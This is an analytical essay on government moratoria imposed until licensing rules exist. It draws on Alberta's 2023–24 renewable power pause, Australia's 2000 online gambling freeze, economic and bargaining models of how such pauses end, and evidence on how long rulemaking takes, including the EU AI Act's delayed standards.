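# Pauses on a New Activity Until Licensing Rules Exist: How Long They Last and How They End

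## What a pause pending rules is and how to judge its ending

A pause pending rules, or moratorium, is a temporary halt that a government places on a new activity, or on newcomers to it, to gain time to write the rules under which the activity may continue. Governments have declared such pauses on power plants, genetically modified crops, mines and laboratory experiments, and more recently people have proposed one on training the most capable AI models. The outcomes vary a good deal, as two cases show.

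In August 2023 the Canadian province of Alberta stopped approving new wind, solar and other renewable power plants. The pause was scheduled to end on 29 February 2024, and it did. The day before, the government announced new limits on where such plants could be built. It turned these limits into binding regulations in December 2024, and the province has continued to approve plants since.

Australia's federal government froze new online gambling services for a year from May 2000. It used the year to study a ban and announced one before the year was over. Parliament then passed the ban as the Interactive Gambling Act 2001, and offering online casino games to people in Australia is still an offence.

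### The parts of a pause

Someone must have the power to impose a pause. In Alberta that was the cabinet, whose order took most people by surprise. The Alberta Utilities Commission, which approves power plants there, announced in *AUC to launch inquiry, implement pause on approvals* (2023) that the halt began immediately. Australia's government had a harder time, because the states and territories license gambling and it first asked them to hold off voluntarily. Only New South Wales and Western Australia backed the idea, according to the Australian Senate committee report *Interactive Gambling (Moratorium) Bill 2000* (2000). The government then turned to legislation, which the Senate voted down once and passed in December 2000, after the Greens senator Bob Brown had forced an exemption for online race betting, according to Internet News' *Federal Senate Passes Online Gambling Moratorium*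 (2000).

A pause may cover only part of an industry. Alberta's applied to renewable plants above one megawatt, but not to gas plants, batteries or amendments to existing wind and solar projects. The freeze under the Parliament of Australia's *Interactive Gambling (Moratorium) Act 2000* covered online casino games, lotteries and bets placed after a match had begun, while betting on races and most sport stayed legal.

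Firms already in business when a pause begins can usually carry on. An Australian gambling site could continue if it had had at least one genuine paying customer before 19 May 2000 and kept the same name and substantially the same service. Lasseters Online, the country's first online casino, did not welcome the year-long freeze. It told the senators that it competed with more than a thousand foreign sites, which the freeze did not cover, and that it could not change its own service to keep up.

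Applicants awaiting a decision fall somewhere in between. The Alberta commission asked developers whether it should stop work on their files, complete the written evidence and then stop, or process everything and withhold only the approval. It chose the last option, according to Mondaq's *Update on the Government of Alberta's Order to Pause Power Plant Approvals*, so work on the files did not have to start again when the pause ended.

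The exit condition is whatever must happen for the pause to end. It can be a finished rule, a new statute, a scientific finding or a date. An expiry date ends the pause automatically unless someone renews it. Both governments set an expiry date, and neither made the pause's end depend on having the new rules ready.

The default outcome is what the law allows if the decision-makers never agree on anything new. Without a new agreement, Alberta's commission would have gone back to approving plants under its old rules, and new gambling sites in Australia could have opened under state licences. If a pause has no expiry date, the default is that the freeze continues, and bargaining models predict that this changes who gains from delay.

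A pause allows time to write licensing rules, which forbid an activity unless an authority has approved the applicant or the project in advance. For example, a motorist needs a licence before driving, while a cyclist can ride without one and be penalised afterwards for breaking traffic laws. Alberta already licensed power plants before its pause, and the Australian states already licensed online casinos. So writing the rules often means revising existing ones that no longer suit the activity.

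Members of Congress have proposed barring US states from passing or enforcing their own AI laws for a period of years, and people also call this a moratorium. It is nearly the reverse of a pause pending rules, because it stops states from regulating while companies carry on.

### Five endings and a test

A pause can come to any of five ends, counting the case where it has not ended at all:

- Workable regime: rules are in force, and firms can get licences under them and use them.
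- Regime on paper: rules exist, but the authority grants few or no licences, or hardly anyone uses them.
- Lapse: the pause ends without the rules for which it was supposed to make time.
- Prohibition: a lasting ban replaces the temporary halt.
- Still frozen: the halt goes on, because someone keeps renewing it or because the exit condition never comes about. This includes a de facto pause, in which no law declares a halt but the authority has stopped deciding applications.

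Any government that publishes a regulation can claim its rules are workable, so the term needs a test. To count as workable, rules must be in force, an authority must be deciding applications under them, some applicants must have received licences and used them, and the rules must have survived any court challenge. Licences in use are the hardest part to fake, because a ministry can issue a regulation and set up an office to administer it without ever approving an applicant.

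The test is deliberately easy to meet. Requiring "many" licences would build in an opinion about how much of the activity there should be, which is often what people were arguing about when the pause began. The test also does not depend on whether the rules are wise.

### How the two cases come out

Alberta's pause ended before its new rules were in place. In February 2024 the ministers had a letter of policy guidance ready, with the changes in law to follow "before the end of 2024", as the law firm BLG (2024) reported. They met that deadline with measures adopted on 6 December, which the Government of Alberta's *Summary of Policy Changes* (2024) lists. Wind and solar developers may build on the best farmland only if they can show that crops or livestock will coexist with the plant, and they must post security for the cost of restoring the site. There are also buffer zones around landscapes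 that the province wants to preserve, where the commission will not accept applications for wind plants, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Policy and Regulatory Changes for Alberta AUC Approvals for Power Plants* (2024).

Rules are now in force, and the Alberta Utilities Commission is deciding applications. Its *Decision 29307-D01-2026* (2026) approved a 268-megawatt solar plant. The Narwhal, a Canadian news outlet, counted 12 renewable projects approved by the commission in 2023, 24 in 2024 and 16 in 2025. The 2024 figure probably overstates approvals under the new rules, because the commission was clearing the backlog from the pause and the regulations did not exist until that December.

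It is much less clear whether developers use the licences. Alberta added 137 megawatts of solar capacity and no wind in 2025, compared with more than two gigawatts of renewables in 2022. Developers have also cancelled several of the projects approved in 2024 and 2025. The grid operator's list of proposed wind and solar projects shrank from 179 in March 2023 to 60 in March 2026, and 41 of those 60 had applied before the pause. The Pembina Institute, which advocates for clean energy, puts cancellations since October 2023 at almost 11 gigawatts, including storage, in *Wind and solar projects in Alberta cancelled at an alarming rate*.

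However, the *Long-Term Adequacy Report* (2026) from AESO, the grid operator, shows that development has not stopped. In August 2026, about 3,000 megawatts of solar and 600 of wind were far enough along to count in its supply forecasts. Another 1,157 megawatts of solar, and no more wind, had the commission's approval but had not reached that stage.

The fairest code for solar is "workable regime", marked provisional. Power plants take years to build, so those that came online in 2025 probably relied on older approvals, and courts have had little time to test regulations that are only two years old. Wind looks closer to "regime on paper". Neither code means that the pause caused the slump. The province also changed its electricity market, transmission charges and industrial carbon price, and The Narwhal's reporters do not attribute the slump to any single one of these.

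Australia is simpler to code, as long as one keeps track of what the freeze covered. The games that were frozen ended up prohibited. Licensed betting on races and sport has survived, but most of it was never frozen, so its survival is not a result of the pause. ACMA's *Action on interactive gambling and gambling advertising* (2026) still reports prohibited services separately from permitted kinds of betting. Between April and June 2026, the regulator made 30 findings against companies for offering prohibited services, mostly casino games, and 24 for offering permitted kinds of betting without an Australian licence.

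Gambling sites kept appearing despite the law, many of them under slightly altered addresses. Internet providers have blocked 1,774 illegal gambling and affiliate sites since November 2019, according to ACMA's *Latest illegal online gambling websites blocked* (2026).

How a pause appears to have ended also depends on when one looks. Australia's freeze expired on 18 May 2001, and Mondaq's *Australia's Interactive Gambling Act 2001 Comes Into Effect* gives 11 July as the date the new Act took effect. Anyone classifying the case in June 2001 would have had to call it a lapse. The same is true of Alberta between March and December 2024. It makes more sense to classify a pause by where the law eventually settles and to record the length of the gap.

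### Why endings are hard to count

Nobody keeps a list of pauses that would let us count how they ended. People remember the ones that went very badly or very well, so a sample drawn from memory can mislead by a wide margin. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 of 100 pauses end in workable rules and 20 in prohibition, and that someone writes up one in ten of the successes but half of the bans. The record then holds 8 successes and 10 bans, and a reader would conclude that pauses produce workable rules 44% of the time instead of 80%. The record could also overstate the success rate if officials mostly write about the pauses they are proud of. The best protection is a list compiled without regard to how the cases turned out, such as every rule an agency wrote over some period.

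Short pauses are the most likely to be missing from the record. A town that halts permits for three months and then adopts an ordinance may leave only a line in the council's minutes. The recorded cases will therefore tend to make pauses look longer than they are.

Even a well-documented pause can have several lengths, depending on which dates are used. Australia's is known as the "12-month moratorium", but the Act received assent only on 21 December 2000, so the criminal offence existed for less than five months. The Australian Government's *Interactive Gambling Bill 2001 Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2001) gives the first day as 18 May 2000, while most other accounts give 19 May. The Federal Register of Legislation shows that the Act stayed on the statute book until March 2010, long after the pause had ended, so a duration taken from that register would be more than nine years.

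Sources disagree about when Alberta's pause ended. The legal pause lasted seven months, and the regulations came sixteen months after it began. In *Premier Smith Converts a Legal Pause on Renewable Energy Projects*, two law scholars, Bankes and Olszynski (2024), argued the day after the legal pause expired that it was continuing de facto. They listed ten rules and decisions still to come, from farmland to transmission costs, and asked why anyone would invest before knowing them. The title of the Environmental Law Centre's *Renewables Moratorium Shifted not Lifted* expresses the same view. The Canada Energy Regulator's *Renewable Energy in Canada*, by contrast, treats the pause as over in early 2024. On the definition used above, the regulator is right, because a de facto pause requires an authority that has stopped deciding, and the commission went on to approve 24 projects that year. The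 scholars were describing investors' reluctance, which is a real effect of unfinished rules but a different thing to measure.

Purpose can be disputed too, and it decides whether a case belongs in the count. The Australian government wrote in its memorandum that it wanted the year to study a permanent ban. An earlier Senate inquiry had recommended both a moratorium and uniform controls on online gambling in the same report, a combination that Labor senators called ambiguous in the Australian Senate's *Minority report by ALP Senators*. If the pause was only ever a step towards a ban, we can learn little from its ending in prohibition about what happens when governments set out to write licensing rules. It seems better to keep the case and note the doubt, since governments often have mixed motives and a strict test of purpose would exclude many other cases.

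Finally, a ban may be the right way to end a pause, because a government that studies an activity may find that it does more harm than good. The Australian study does not settle whether that was the case there. Officials found that the federal government had the power to impose a ban, that no technical method would fully keep Australians off foreign sites, and that the economic benefit might be "modest or small" before counting the cost of putting a ban into practice. The ministers most worried about problem gambling could use these findings to support a ban, but online casinos could argue from them that a ban would achieve too little for its cost.

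A pause can end in workable rules that draw little on what was learned during it. The Alberta Utilities Commission's *AUC inquiry into the ongoing economic, orderly and efficient development* (2024) estimated that renewable plants would take up less than 1% of the province's class 2 farmland, which is among its best, by 2041, even if developers built all of them there. The commission's options ranged from no limits based on land class to outright restrictions. The government chose restrictions and announced them two weeks before it published the report.

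## What economic and bargaining models predict

Alberta's inquiry was able to estimate how much farmland solar plants would use before any more were built. Economists can say fairly exactly when it is worthwhile to wait for this kind of information, but their models treat the government as a single decision-maker. Many pauses end only when several parties agree, and bargaining models cover those cases.

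### The value of waiting

In the standard case, the owner of a tract of wild land can develop it now or later, but cannot turn it back into wilderness once it is built up. Leaving the land alone this year keeps both choices open, which is worth something if people may know more by next year. Economists call this the quasi-option value of waiting. The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and to work by the French economist Claude Henry in the same year. According to the OECD, quasi-option value requires uncertainty, a step that cannot be undone, and a chance to learn.

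Suppose a new activity is worth 100 to society if it is safe and −200 if it is not. There is a 30% chance that it is unsafe, and nobody can undo it once it starts. Going ahead now is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10. Suppose the government instead waits a year, learns whether the activity is safe, and allows it only if it is. That is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 = 63, where the 0.9 discounts for the year's delay. If nobody learns anything during the year, the government faces the same gamble, now worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

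Usually nobody knows how long the answer will take. Let q be the chance each year that the answer and the rules arrive together, and let V be the value of waiting. After a year the government either has its answer, worth 70, or is still waiting, so V = 0.9 × [70q + (1 − q)V]. Solving for V gives V = 63q/(0.1 + 0.9q).

| Chance per year of an answer and rules | Average wait | Value of waiting (going ahead now = 10) |
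|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 year | 63 |
| 50% | 2 years | 57 |
| 20% | 5 years | 45 |
| 10% | 10 years | 33 |
| 5% | 20 years | 22 |
| 2% | 50 years | 11 |
| 1% | 100 years | 6 |

Waiting becomes worse than going ahead when q is under about 1.9%, which means an average wait of more than 50 years. This apparent case for almost any pause depends heavily on the assumed 30% chance of harm. If the chance of harm is 10%, going ahead now is worth 70 and a one-year wait that ends in an answer is worth 81. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the chance of getting an answer is at least 39% a year, which means an average wait of no more than about two and a half years. If the chance of harm is above one third, going ahead without an answer has a negative expected value, so no pause is too long. Two people who disagree about whether a pause has lasted too long may therefore be disagreeing about the risk.

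Waiting can also do permanent damage. The OECD notes that costs can be irreversible, as when firms buy equipment with only one use, such as fishing fleets. A pause can leave such equipment idle and drive specialists into other work. If each year of delay destroyed 30% of the activity's value instead of 10%, waiting would be worthwhile only if the chance of getting the answer were at least about 7% a year.

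*Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator whom others will judge later, once they know how things turned out. Such a regulator limits or delays approval even when it expects no new information. In the example, approving an unsafe activity would leave it regretting a loss of 200, while delaying a safe one for a year would leave it regretting a loss of only 10. If it cares most about its worst possible regret, it waits, and a year later it faces the same comparison, so a de facto pause can arise without anyone having decided on one.

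### When learning requires the activity

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann 1985) calls this "independent learning". The assumption fails for many activities. For example, a drug's long-term side effects may become clear only after many people have taken it. If an activity has to happen before anyone can learn about it, a complete halt reduces q to zero. In the example above, a pause that lasts until the answer arrives is then worth nothing, and one that simply ends after a year is worth 9, compared with 10 for going ahead at once.

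Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, model this opposite case. A regulator can block an activity at the start, or it can allow the activity, observe the results and then order the firm to stop, at some cost. They prove that the regulator should block at the start only if it expects the activity to do more harm than good and stopping it later would be costly enough.

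The earlier example shows how the value of a trial depends on the cost of stopping. Suppose that a tenth of the gain or harm falls in the first year, and that by the end of that year it is clear whether the activity is safe. If it is unsafe, society loses 20 and then bears a cost k to stop it. A trial is therefore worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × (20 + k), or 64 − 0.3k. If k is small, that is about as good as a one-year pause in which the same information emerges without a trial. If the chance of harm is 50%, going ahead permanently is worth −50, but a trial is worth 40 − 0.5k, which is positive as long as k is below 80.

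Uncertainty has opposite effects in the two approaches. If information will arrive without the activity going ahead, a wider spread of possible outcomes makes waiting more valuable. In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model, a wider spread makes the regulator more willing to let the activity start, because there is more to learn from watching it. Uncertainty is therefore an argument for a pause only if someone can learn more during the pause.

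Governments can learn about an activity while limiting its harm by allowing pilots, which keep early harm small, or by granting experimental licences that they can withdraw later. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a firm that tests a product before approval and a regulator that continues to learn about it afterwards. Both update their estimate of the probability that the product is good as results come in. In the best arrangement, the product goes on sale if the estimate rises to a high threshold, and testing stops permanently if it falls to a low one. After approval, the regulator withdraws the product only if the estimate falls to a third threshold between those two, so a licence can remain in force after some bad results.

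How strict the regulator should be depends on how much of the benefit the firm keeps. A firm that develops a vaccine pays for all the testing but collects only part of the benefit, so it tends to test too little. In such cases Henry and colleagues favour easier approval and no liability for harm. If the firm keeps nearly all the benefit, it experiments too much, and liability helps limit this.

Testing periods before approval vary widely in practice. New drugs take an average of twelve years from the first laboratory testing to approval in the United States, whereas the tests for the Boeing 737 MAX took less than two. Henry and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the heavier liability that aircraft makers face. The 737 MAX also shows the harm that can result from learning after approval. Regulators grounded it in 2019, only after two crashes had killed 346 people.

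Licences that a regulator can withdraw have other problems. Fear of a later reversal can deter a firm from a profitable and useful activity, and Ottaviani and Wickelgren find cases where the regulator does better to promise never to revisit its decision. A firm can also make itself hard to stop. They give the example of Facebook, which bought WhatsApp in 2014 and then began integrating the two platforms, making a break-up more expensive. Above all, a trial helps only if most of the harm comes slowly enough for someone to stop it. If an unsafe activity does all 200 of its damage at once, the trial in the first example is worth 10, the same as going ahead with no plan.

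Regulators can also open an activity gradually, instead of halting it or opening it to everyone. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study technologies such as generative AI, which could raise productivity in many sectors but whose dangers society discovers only over time. In their model, the best path is gradual adoption, typically slow at first and then faster. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress calls for slower adoption. They do not expect firms to follow this path on their own, because firms do not bear all the damage. For example, a social media company might profit from disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. Licensing a few uses first fits the model better than a complete freeze followed by a sudden opening.

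### Who gains from a stalemate

Even a government that knows what it wants may need the consent of a second chamber, a coalition partner or other countries. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, showed that the result then depends heavily on the default outcome. In their model, officials who want to spend as much as possible put a single budget to the voters, who can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a level fixed by law. The worse that level is for the voters, the bigger the budget they will accept.

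Romer and Rosenthal proposed testing this on school budgets in Oregon, where the default budget depended on what a district had spent in 1916 and was often zero. In 1987 the state raised the default to at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this sharply limited districts' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the default. Although the result concerns schools, it is evidence that changing the default affects the outcome of bargaining.

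In an example of this applied to a pause, the possible rules range from 0 (prohibition) to 10 (no rules). A cautious party's ideal is 3 and a permissive party's is 8. Both must agree to any new rules, and each prefers whatever is closer to its ideal.

Without a pause, the activity continues freely while the parties negotiate, so the default is 10. This is only 2 away from the permissive party's ideal of 8, so that party will accept nothing below 6. The cautious party is 7 away from its ideal of 3 and would accept almost anything. They settle between 6 and 8, since both prefer 8 to anything higher. Under a pause with no expiry date, the default is 0. The cautious party is now only 3 from its ideal and will accept nothing above 6, while the permissive party is 8 away and badly wants a deal. They settle between 3 and 6, although neither party has changed its mind about the activity.

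Within each range, the party that makes the final offer does best. The permissive party could get 8 without a pause and 6 with one, and the cautious party could get 6 without a pause and 3 with one.

If the cautious party's ideal level of activity is 0, the pause already gives it everything it wants, so it will reject any rules and the pause will never end, regardless of the evidence. The pause on commercial whaling is a possible case, since it continues by default, which suits the countries that oppose whaling. In practice, the permissive party might still end the pause by conceding something on another issue, which this model leaves out.

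A harsh freeze can be easier to end than a mild one. A cautious party whose ideal is 3 finds a total freeze too strict, so it will accept rules up to 6 to escape it. If the freeze allowed some activity and stood at 2, the same party would accept nothing above 4, and at 3 it would have no reason to negotiate. Exemptions that make a pause easier to live with may therefore make it last longer. Exempting incumbents could have a similar effect, because a freeze on newcomers protects incumbents from competition. Lasseters Online was an exception because Australia's freeze did not cover its foreign competitors.

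### What an expiry date changes

An expiry date switches the default from 0 to 10, because the activity is unrestricted again once the date has passed. Stalling therefore helps the permissive party, which only has to block new rules and wait, whereas under an open-ended pause it helps the cautious party. Just before the date, the parties are back in the range from 6 to 8, as if there had never been a pause.

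The parties have more room for a deal earlier. Suppose both expect the freeze to last for half of the period they care about, with no rules for the other half. If they failed to agree, each would be an average of 5 away from its ideal, so both would accept anything from 3 to 8.

The US ban on certain assault weapons, one of the laws with an expiry date mentioned in *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007), illustrates the advantage of stalling. Congress passed the ban in 1994 with a ten-year limit. Some members later proposed making it permanent, but Congress did not do so, and the ban lapsed in 2004 without its opponents having to win a repeal vote.

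All this assumes that neither party can renew the pause alone. If a cautious cabinet can extend it by order, an expiry date changes little. If both parties must agree, renewal depends on what the law would be without the pause. Oh (2015) makes this argument about temporary laws in general in *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*. A permissive party with an ideal of 8 would prefer no rules to another year's freeze. If its ideal were 4, it would prefer the freeze, and the two parties might renew it several times while officials finished drafting the rules.

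An expiry date can also strengthen whoever writes the proposal. In the 1970s, members of Congress wanted federal programmes to be reviewed from scratch every five years to eliminate wasteful ones. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this could backfire, because Congress might approve an inflated budget to keep an essential programme from ending. Similarly, a ministry that presents its licensing rules a week before a pause expires can expect less resistance from people who fear a lapse.

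Gersen is more hopeful about expiry dates. The only formal difference between a temporary law and a permanent one is that the temporary law lapses by default, but this matters a great deal because passing laws takes so much effort. An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider the subject when they know more and any initial panic has faded. It also gives lobbyists a reason to be honest, since they will have to lobby again when the law expires. Finally, it puts the subject on the agenda. In 1992, expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of about 56% of the committee chairs in Congress.

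But legislators do not always use what they have learned. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers, and later made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. It also let a tax break for employer-provided legal services lapse in 1992. Gersen calls the evidence anecdotal and finds no general tendency to renew or drop temporary laws. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, is more sceptical, arguing that expiry dates do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The option-value example suggests that Kysar would be right when nobody has gathered information in the meantime, since a second look would then add little.

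A temporary law is also a poor way to find out how firms would behave under a permanent one, because they may rush to use a benefit before it disappears or put off costly changes in the hope that the law will lapse. Gersen therefore thinks temporary laws work better when the missing information comes from sources other than firms' response to the law, such as scientific research. A pause can give researchers time, but it will not show how firms would behave under the future licensing rules.

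### People who do not know whether they will gain

Voters may reject ending a pause even if most of them would benefit from ending it. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) gives an example, restated here with 100 voters. A reform would make 60 of them better off by 20 each and 40 worse off by 20 each. Forty of the winners already know they will gain. The other 60 voters know only that 20 of them will win and 40 will lose. Each of these 60 has a one-in-three chance of gaining 20 and a two-in-three chance of losing 20, an expected loss of about 7, so they vote no and the reform fails by 60 to 40.

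The same uncertainty can also lead people to vote for a reform that most of them later regret, but they then find out who has lost and can vote to reverse it. If they reject a reform, they don't learn who would have gained or lost, so the next vote goes the same way. Fernandez and Rodrik were thinking of trade policy. In South Korea, Chile and Turkey, authoritarian governments opened up trade against the wishes of business, which later became the policy's strongest defender.

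A pause can get stuck in the same way. While it lasts, nobody holds a licence under the new rules, and firms and neighbours cannot tell whether the rules would benefit them. Compensating the losers might help, but Fernandez and Rodrik point out that the winning majority could later break its promise. In a reply also called *Resistance to Reform*, Ciccone (2004) shows that a reform may last once it has begun, because people move into the activities that benefit from it and then vote to keep it. Some of them would have rejected it if they had known from the start how it would affect them. This suggests that the first licences after a pause are the hardest to get approved.

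### Predictions to test

These models make several predictions that the history of actual pauses could prove wrong:

- Pauses without an expiry date should last longer than those with one, and end in stricter rules. They should be longest where people who want a permanent ban can veto any new rules. A simple comparison could mislead, though, because governments may set a date mainly when they already expect a quick agreement.
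- Pauses with an expiry date should lapse more often, particularly where renewal needs the consent of people who want the activity to go ahead.
- Governments should renew a pause more readily if its end would leave no rules at all than if an older licensing system would take over again, as it did in Alberta.
- A pause with a funded inquiry into a question that someone can answer without the activity should end in a workable regime more often than one without. If the answer depends on the activity itself, pauses that allow pilots should do better than complete halts.
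- Pauses that exempt incumbents should last longer, unless the incumbents also face competitors whom the pause does not cover.
- Governments should rarely bring a pause back once firms have received licences and invested on the strength of them. Frequent reversals at that stage would count against Ciccone's argument.

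## How long licensing rules take to write

A pause with an expiry date works as intended only if the licensing rules are ready by that date. Nobody has timed the rule-writing for a large set of pauses, so the best guide is how long agencies take to write regulations in general. Most of the data come from the United States, where federal agencies all follow roughly the same steps.

### Where the time goes

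An American agency first gathers data and drafts a rule. It publishes the draft as a proposed rule, and anyone may comment on it. After considering the comments, the agency publishes a final rule. A White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, reviews the more important rules before the proposal and again before the final version, and generally has 90 days for each review. Once the rule is final, opponents can challenge it in court, and a judge may send it back to the agency.

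The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, timed 16 rules from the start of work to the final text for its report *Federal Rulemaking* (2009). The rules took just over four years on average and ranged from eight months to almost 14 years. The average was just over a year for the four rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, just over three years for the Department of Transportation's, five and a half years for the Environmental Protection Agency's, and seven years for the Food and Drug Administration's.

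Most of the time it takes to write a rule passes before the public sees a draft. By GAO's figures, the average rule took about 2.6 years to be proposed and another 1.6 to become final. The first figure is probably too low, because officials told GAO that staff sometimes work on an issue for years before a rulemaking officially begins. A government that drafts its rules before it declares a pause could therefore make the pause much shorter.

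The size of a rule explained little of the variation, and some minor rules took as long as major ones. Officials blamed complexity, the number of reviews and changes in their managers' priorities. Rules on new subjects are not always slow to write. The rule on private human space flight, then an almost entirely new activity, took 23 months, less than half the average for the 16 rules.

GAO chose the rules at random from four agencies and warned that they do not represent all rules. It considered only rules that the agencies finished between January 2006 and May 2008. This excluded rules that an agency had abandoned or was still writing, which makes rulemaking look faster than it is.

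The Dodd-Frank Act, which overhauled American financial regulation in July 2010, provides a check on this. It required about 400 new rules, and the law firm Davis Polk counted those still missing in its *Dodd-Frank Two-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2012), *Dodd-Frank Three-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2013), *Dodd-Frank Four-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2014) and, after six years, *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2016). The one-year figure below uses the firm's projection in InvestmentNews' *Missed Dodd-Frank deadlines pile up on eve of anniversary* (2011).

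| Years since the start | GAO's 16 rules: unfinished | All Dodd-Frank rules: unfinished | Dodd-Frank rules past their deadline: unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | about 88% | – |
| 2 | 63% | 69% | 62% |
| 3 | 50% | 60% | 62% |
| 4 | 44% | 48% | 45% |
| 6 | 25% | 30% | 23% |

The two sets of rules took surprisingly similar amounts of time, even though GAO counts from when an agency begins work and the Dodd-Frank times are counted from when the president signed the law. A one-year pause that depended on these rules would have expired with seven out of eight unfinished, and a two-year pause with about two thirds unfinished. Alberta's sixteen months from pause to regulations was quick by comparison, since only three of GAO's 16 rules took less time.

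Part of the similarity is probably a coincidence. Dodd-Frank gave most of its rulemaking to financial regulators such as the SEC, the fastest agency in GAO's sample, and they still took nearly four years to finish half of it. They had to write hundreds of rules at once, many of them harder than the SEC rules GAO sampled. An agency's usual speed may therefore be a poor guide to how fast it could write a whole licensing system.

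### What deadlines do

Congress often sets deadlines for agencies to issue rules, as Wu (2025) notes in the *New York University Law Review*, and a single 1984 law on hazardous waste set at least 44 for the Environmental Protection Agency. Agencies have missed more than 1,400 such deadlines, according to Mastrodimos (2023) in the *Stanford Law Review*. That total is hard to interpret without knowing how many deadlines agencies met, which is why the Dodd-Frank counts are useful.

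Davis Polk counted a deadline as "met" if the final rule existed on the day of the report, even if it had come out years late. The 77% of deadlines counted as met after six years therefore includes rules that were finished late. For 32 of the 271 deadlines that had passed, agencies had not even proposed a rule.

Deadlines may still help, because the same rules might have taken even longer without them. Officials told GAO that a rule with a deadline from Congress or a court may move faster, while other rules wait because staff are busy. If so, a deadline speeds up one rule partly by slowing down others. This can work for a single licensing rule that a government cares about, but not for 400 rules that all have deadlines.

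Agencies can also save time by consulting less, so Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, examine public participation and the use of alternative procedures as well as how long agencies take. This matters for pauses because a workable licensing regime has to survive in court, and a rule finished on time by skipping steps may be easier to overturn.

Usually nothing happens automatically when an agency misses a deadline. Someone has to sue, and a court may then order the agency to act. Courts have done this even when the task is hard. In 2018, a federal appeals court upheld an order that gave the Department of Energy two years to remove at least a ton of plutonium from South Carolina. Congress can also penalize lateness by writing a "hammer provision" into the law, under which a default takes effect if the agency is late. The R Street Institute (2018), a think tank,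 lists these provisions among the ways Congress constrains agencies.

An open-ended pause resembles a hammer that hits the wrong party, because late rules cost the applicants and not the agency.

### The European Union's AI Act

The best-documented AI example is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and set dates for several kinds of rule. Those dates can now be compared with what happened. The Act is neither a pause nor licensing in the full sense, because companies could keep selling AI systems while officials worked out the details, and only some systems need an outside body's approval.

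| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 May 2025 | Published 10 July 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Began on time |
| Technical standards for high-risk systems | April 2025 | First one took effect 14 October 2026 |
| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | 2 February 2026 | Draft out by June 2026 |
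| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems include AI used for hiring, credit assessment and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The Act states their makers' duties in general terms and leaves the detail to technical standards. Using a standard is optional, but a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers.

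In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the European Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025. They reported "significant delays" in September 2024. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) then gave them a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks away, for standards on ten subjects. They missed that deadline too, and they probably weren't aiming for it, because three weeks after it passed, the drafting committee's slides in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) gave the deadline as August 2026.

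The committee, which had participants from more than 20 countries, explained that the standards were complex and the first of their kind, that consensus took time, and that many of its experts had never drafted a standard. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the work. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that did well in public consultation could skip the formal vote, and its drafters would deal with any comments in the next version. The two bodies called this "exceptional and temporary". The law firm CMS reported that critics thought it weakened the principle of consensus, and that some of the drafters expected serious harm to standardisation.

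The first standard, on how companies should manage quality, came out in July 2026, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced. It gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). That was almost three and a half years after the Commission's request. The other standards were still in development in October, according to an updated version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). In late November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for the drafting to be more open.

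The Commission also missed the February 2026 date for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, because it wanted more time to take in comments, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. Several member states had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules. A draft was available by June, when the law firm Arthur Cox described it in *EU AI Act* (2026).

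Because the standards were missing, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk duties and link their starting date to the availability of standards or other support. Its vice-president Henna Virkkunen insisted that this was "not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates and agreed on them in May 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026). Fixed dates let companies plan, but if the standards are late again, legislators would have to decide again whether to postpone the duties.

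The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time, because the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still too demanding.

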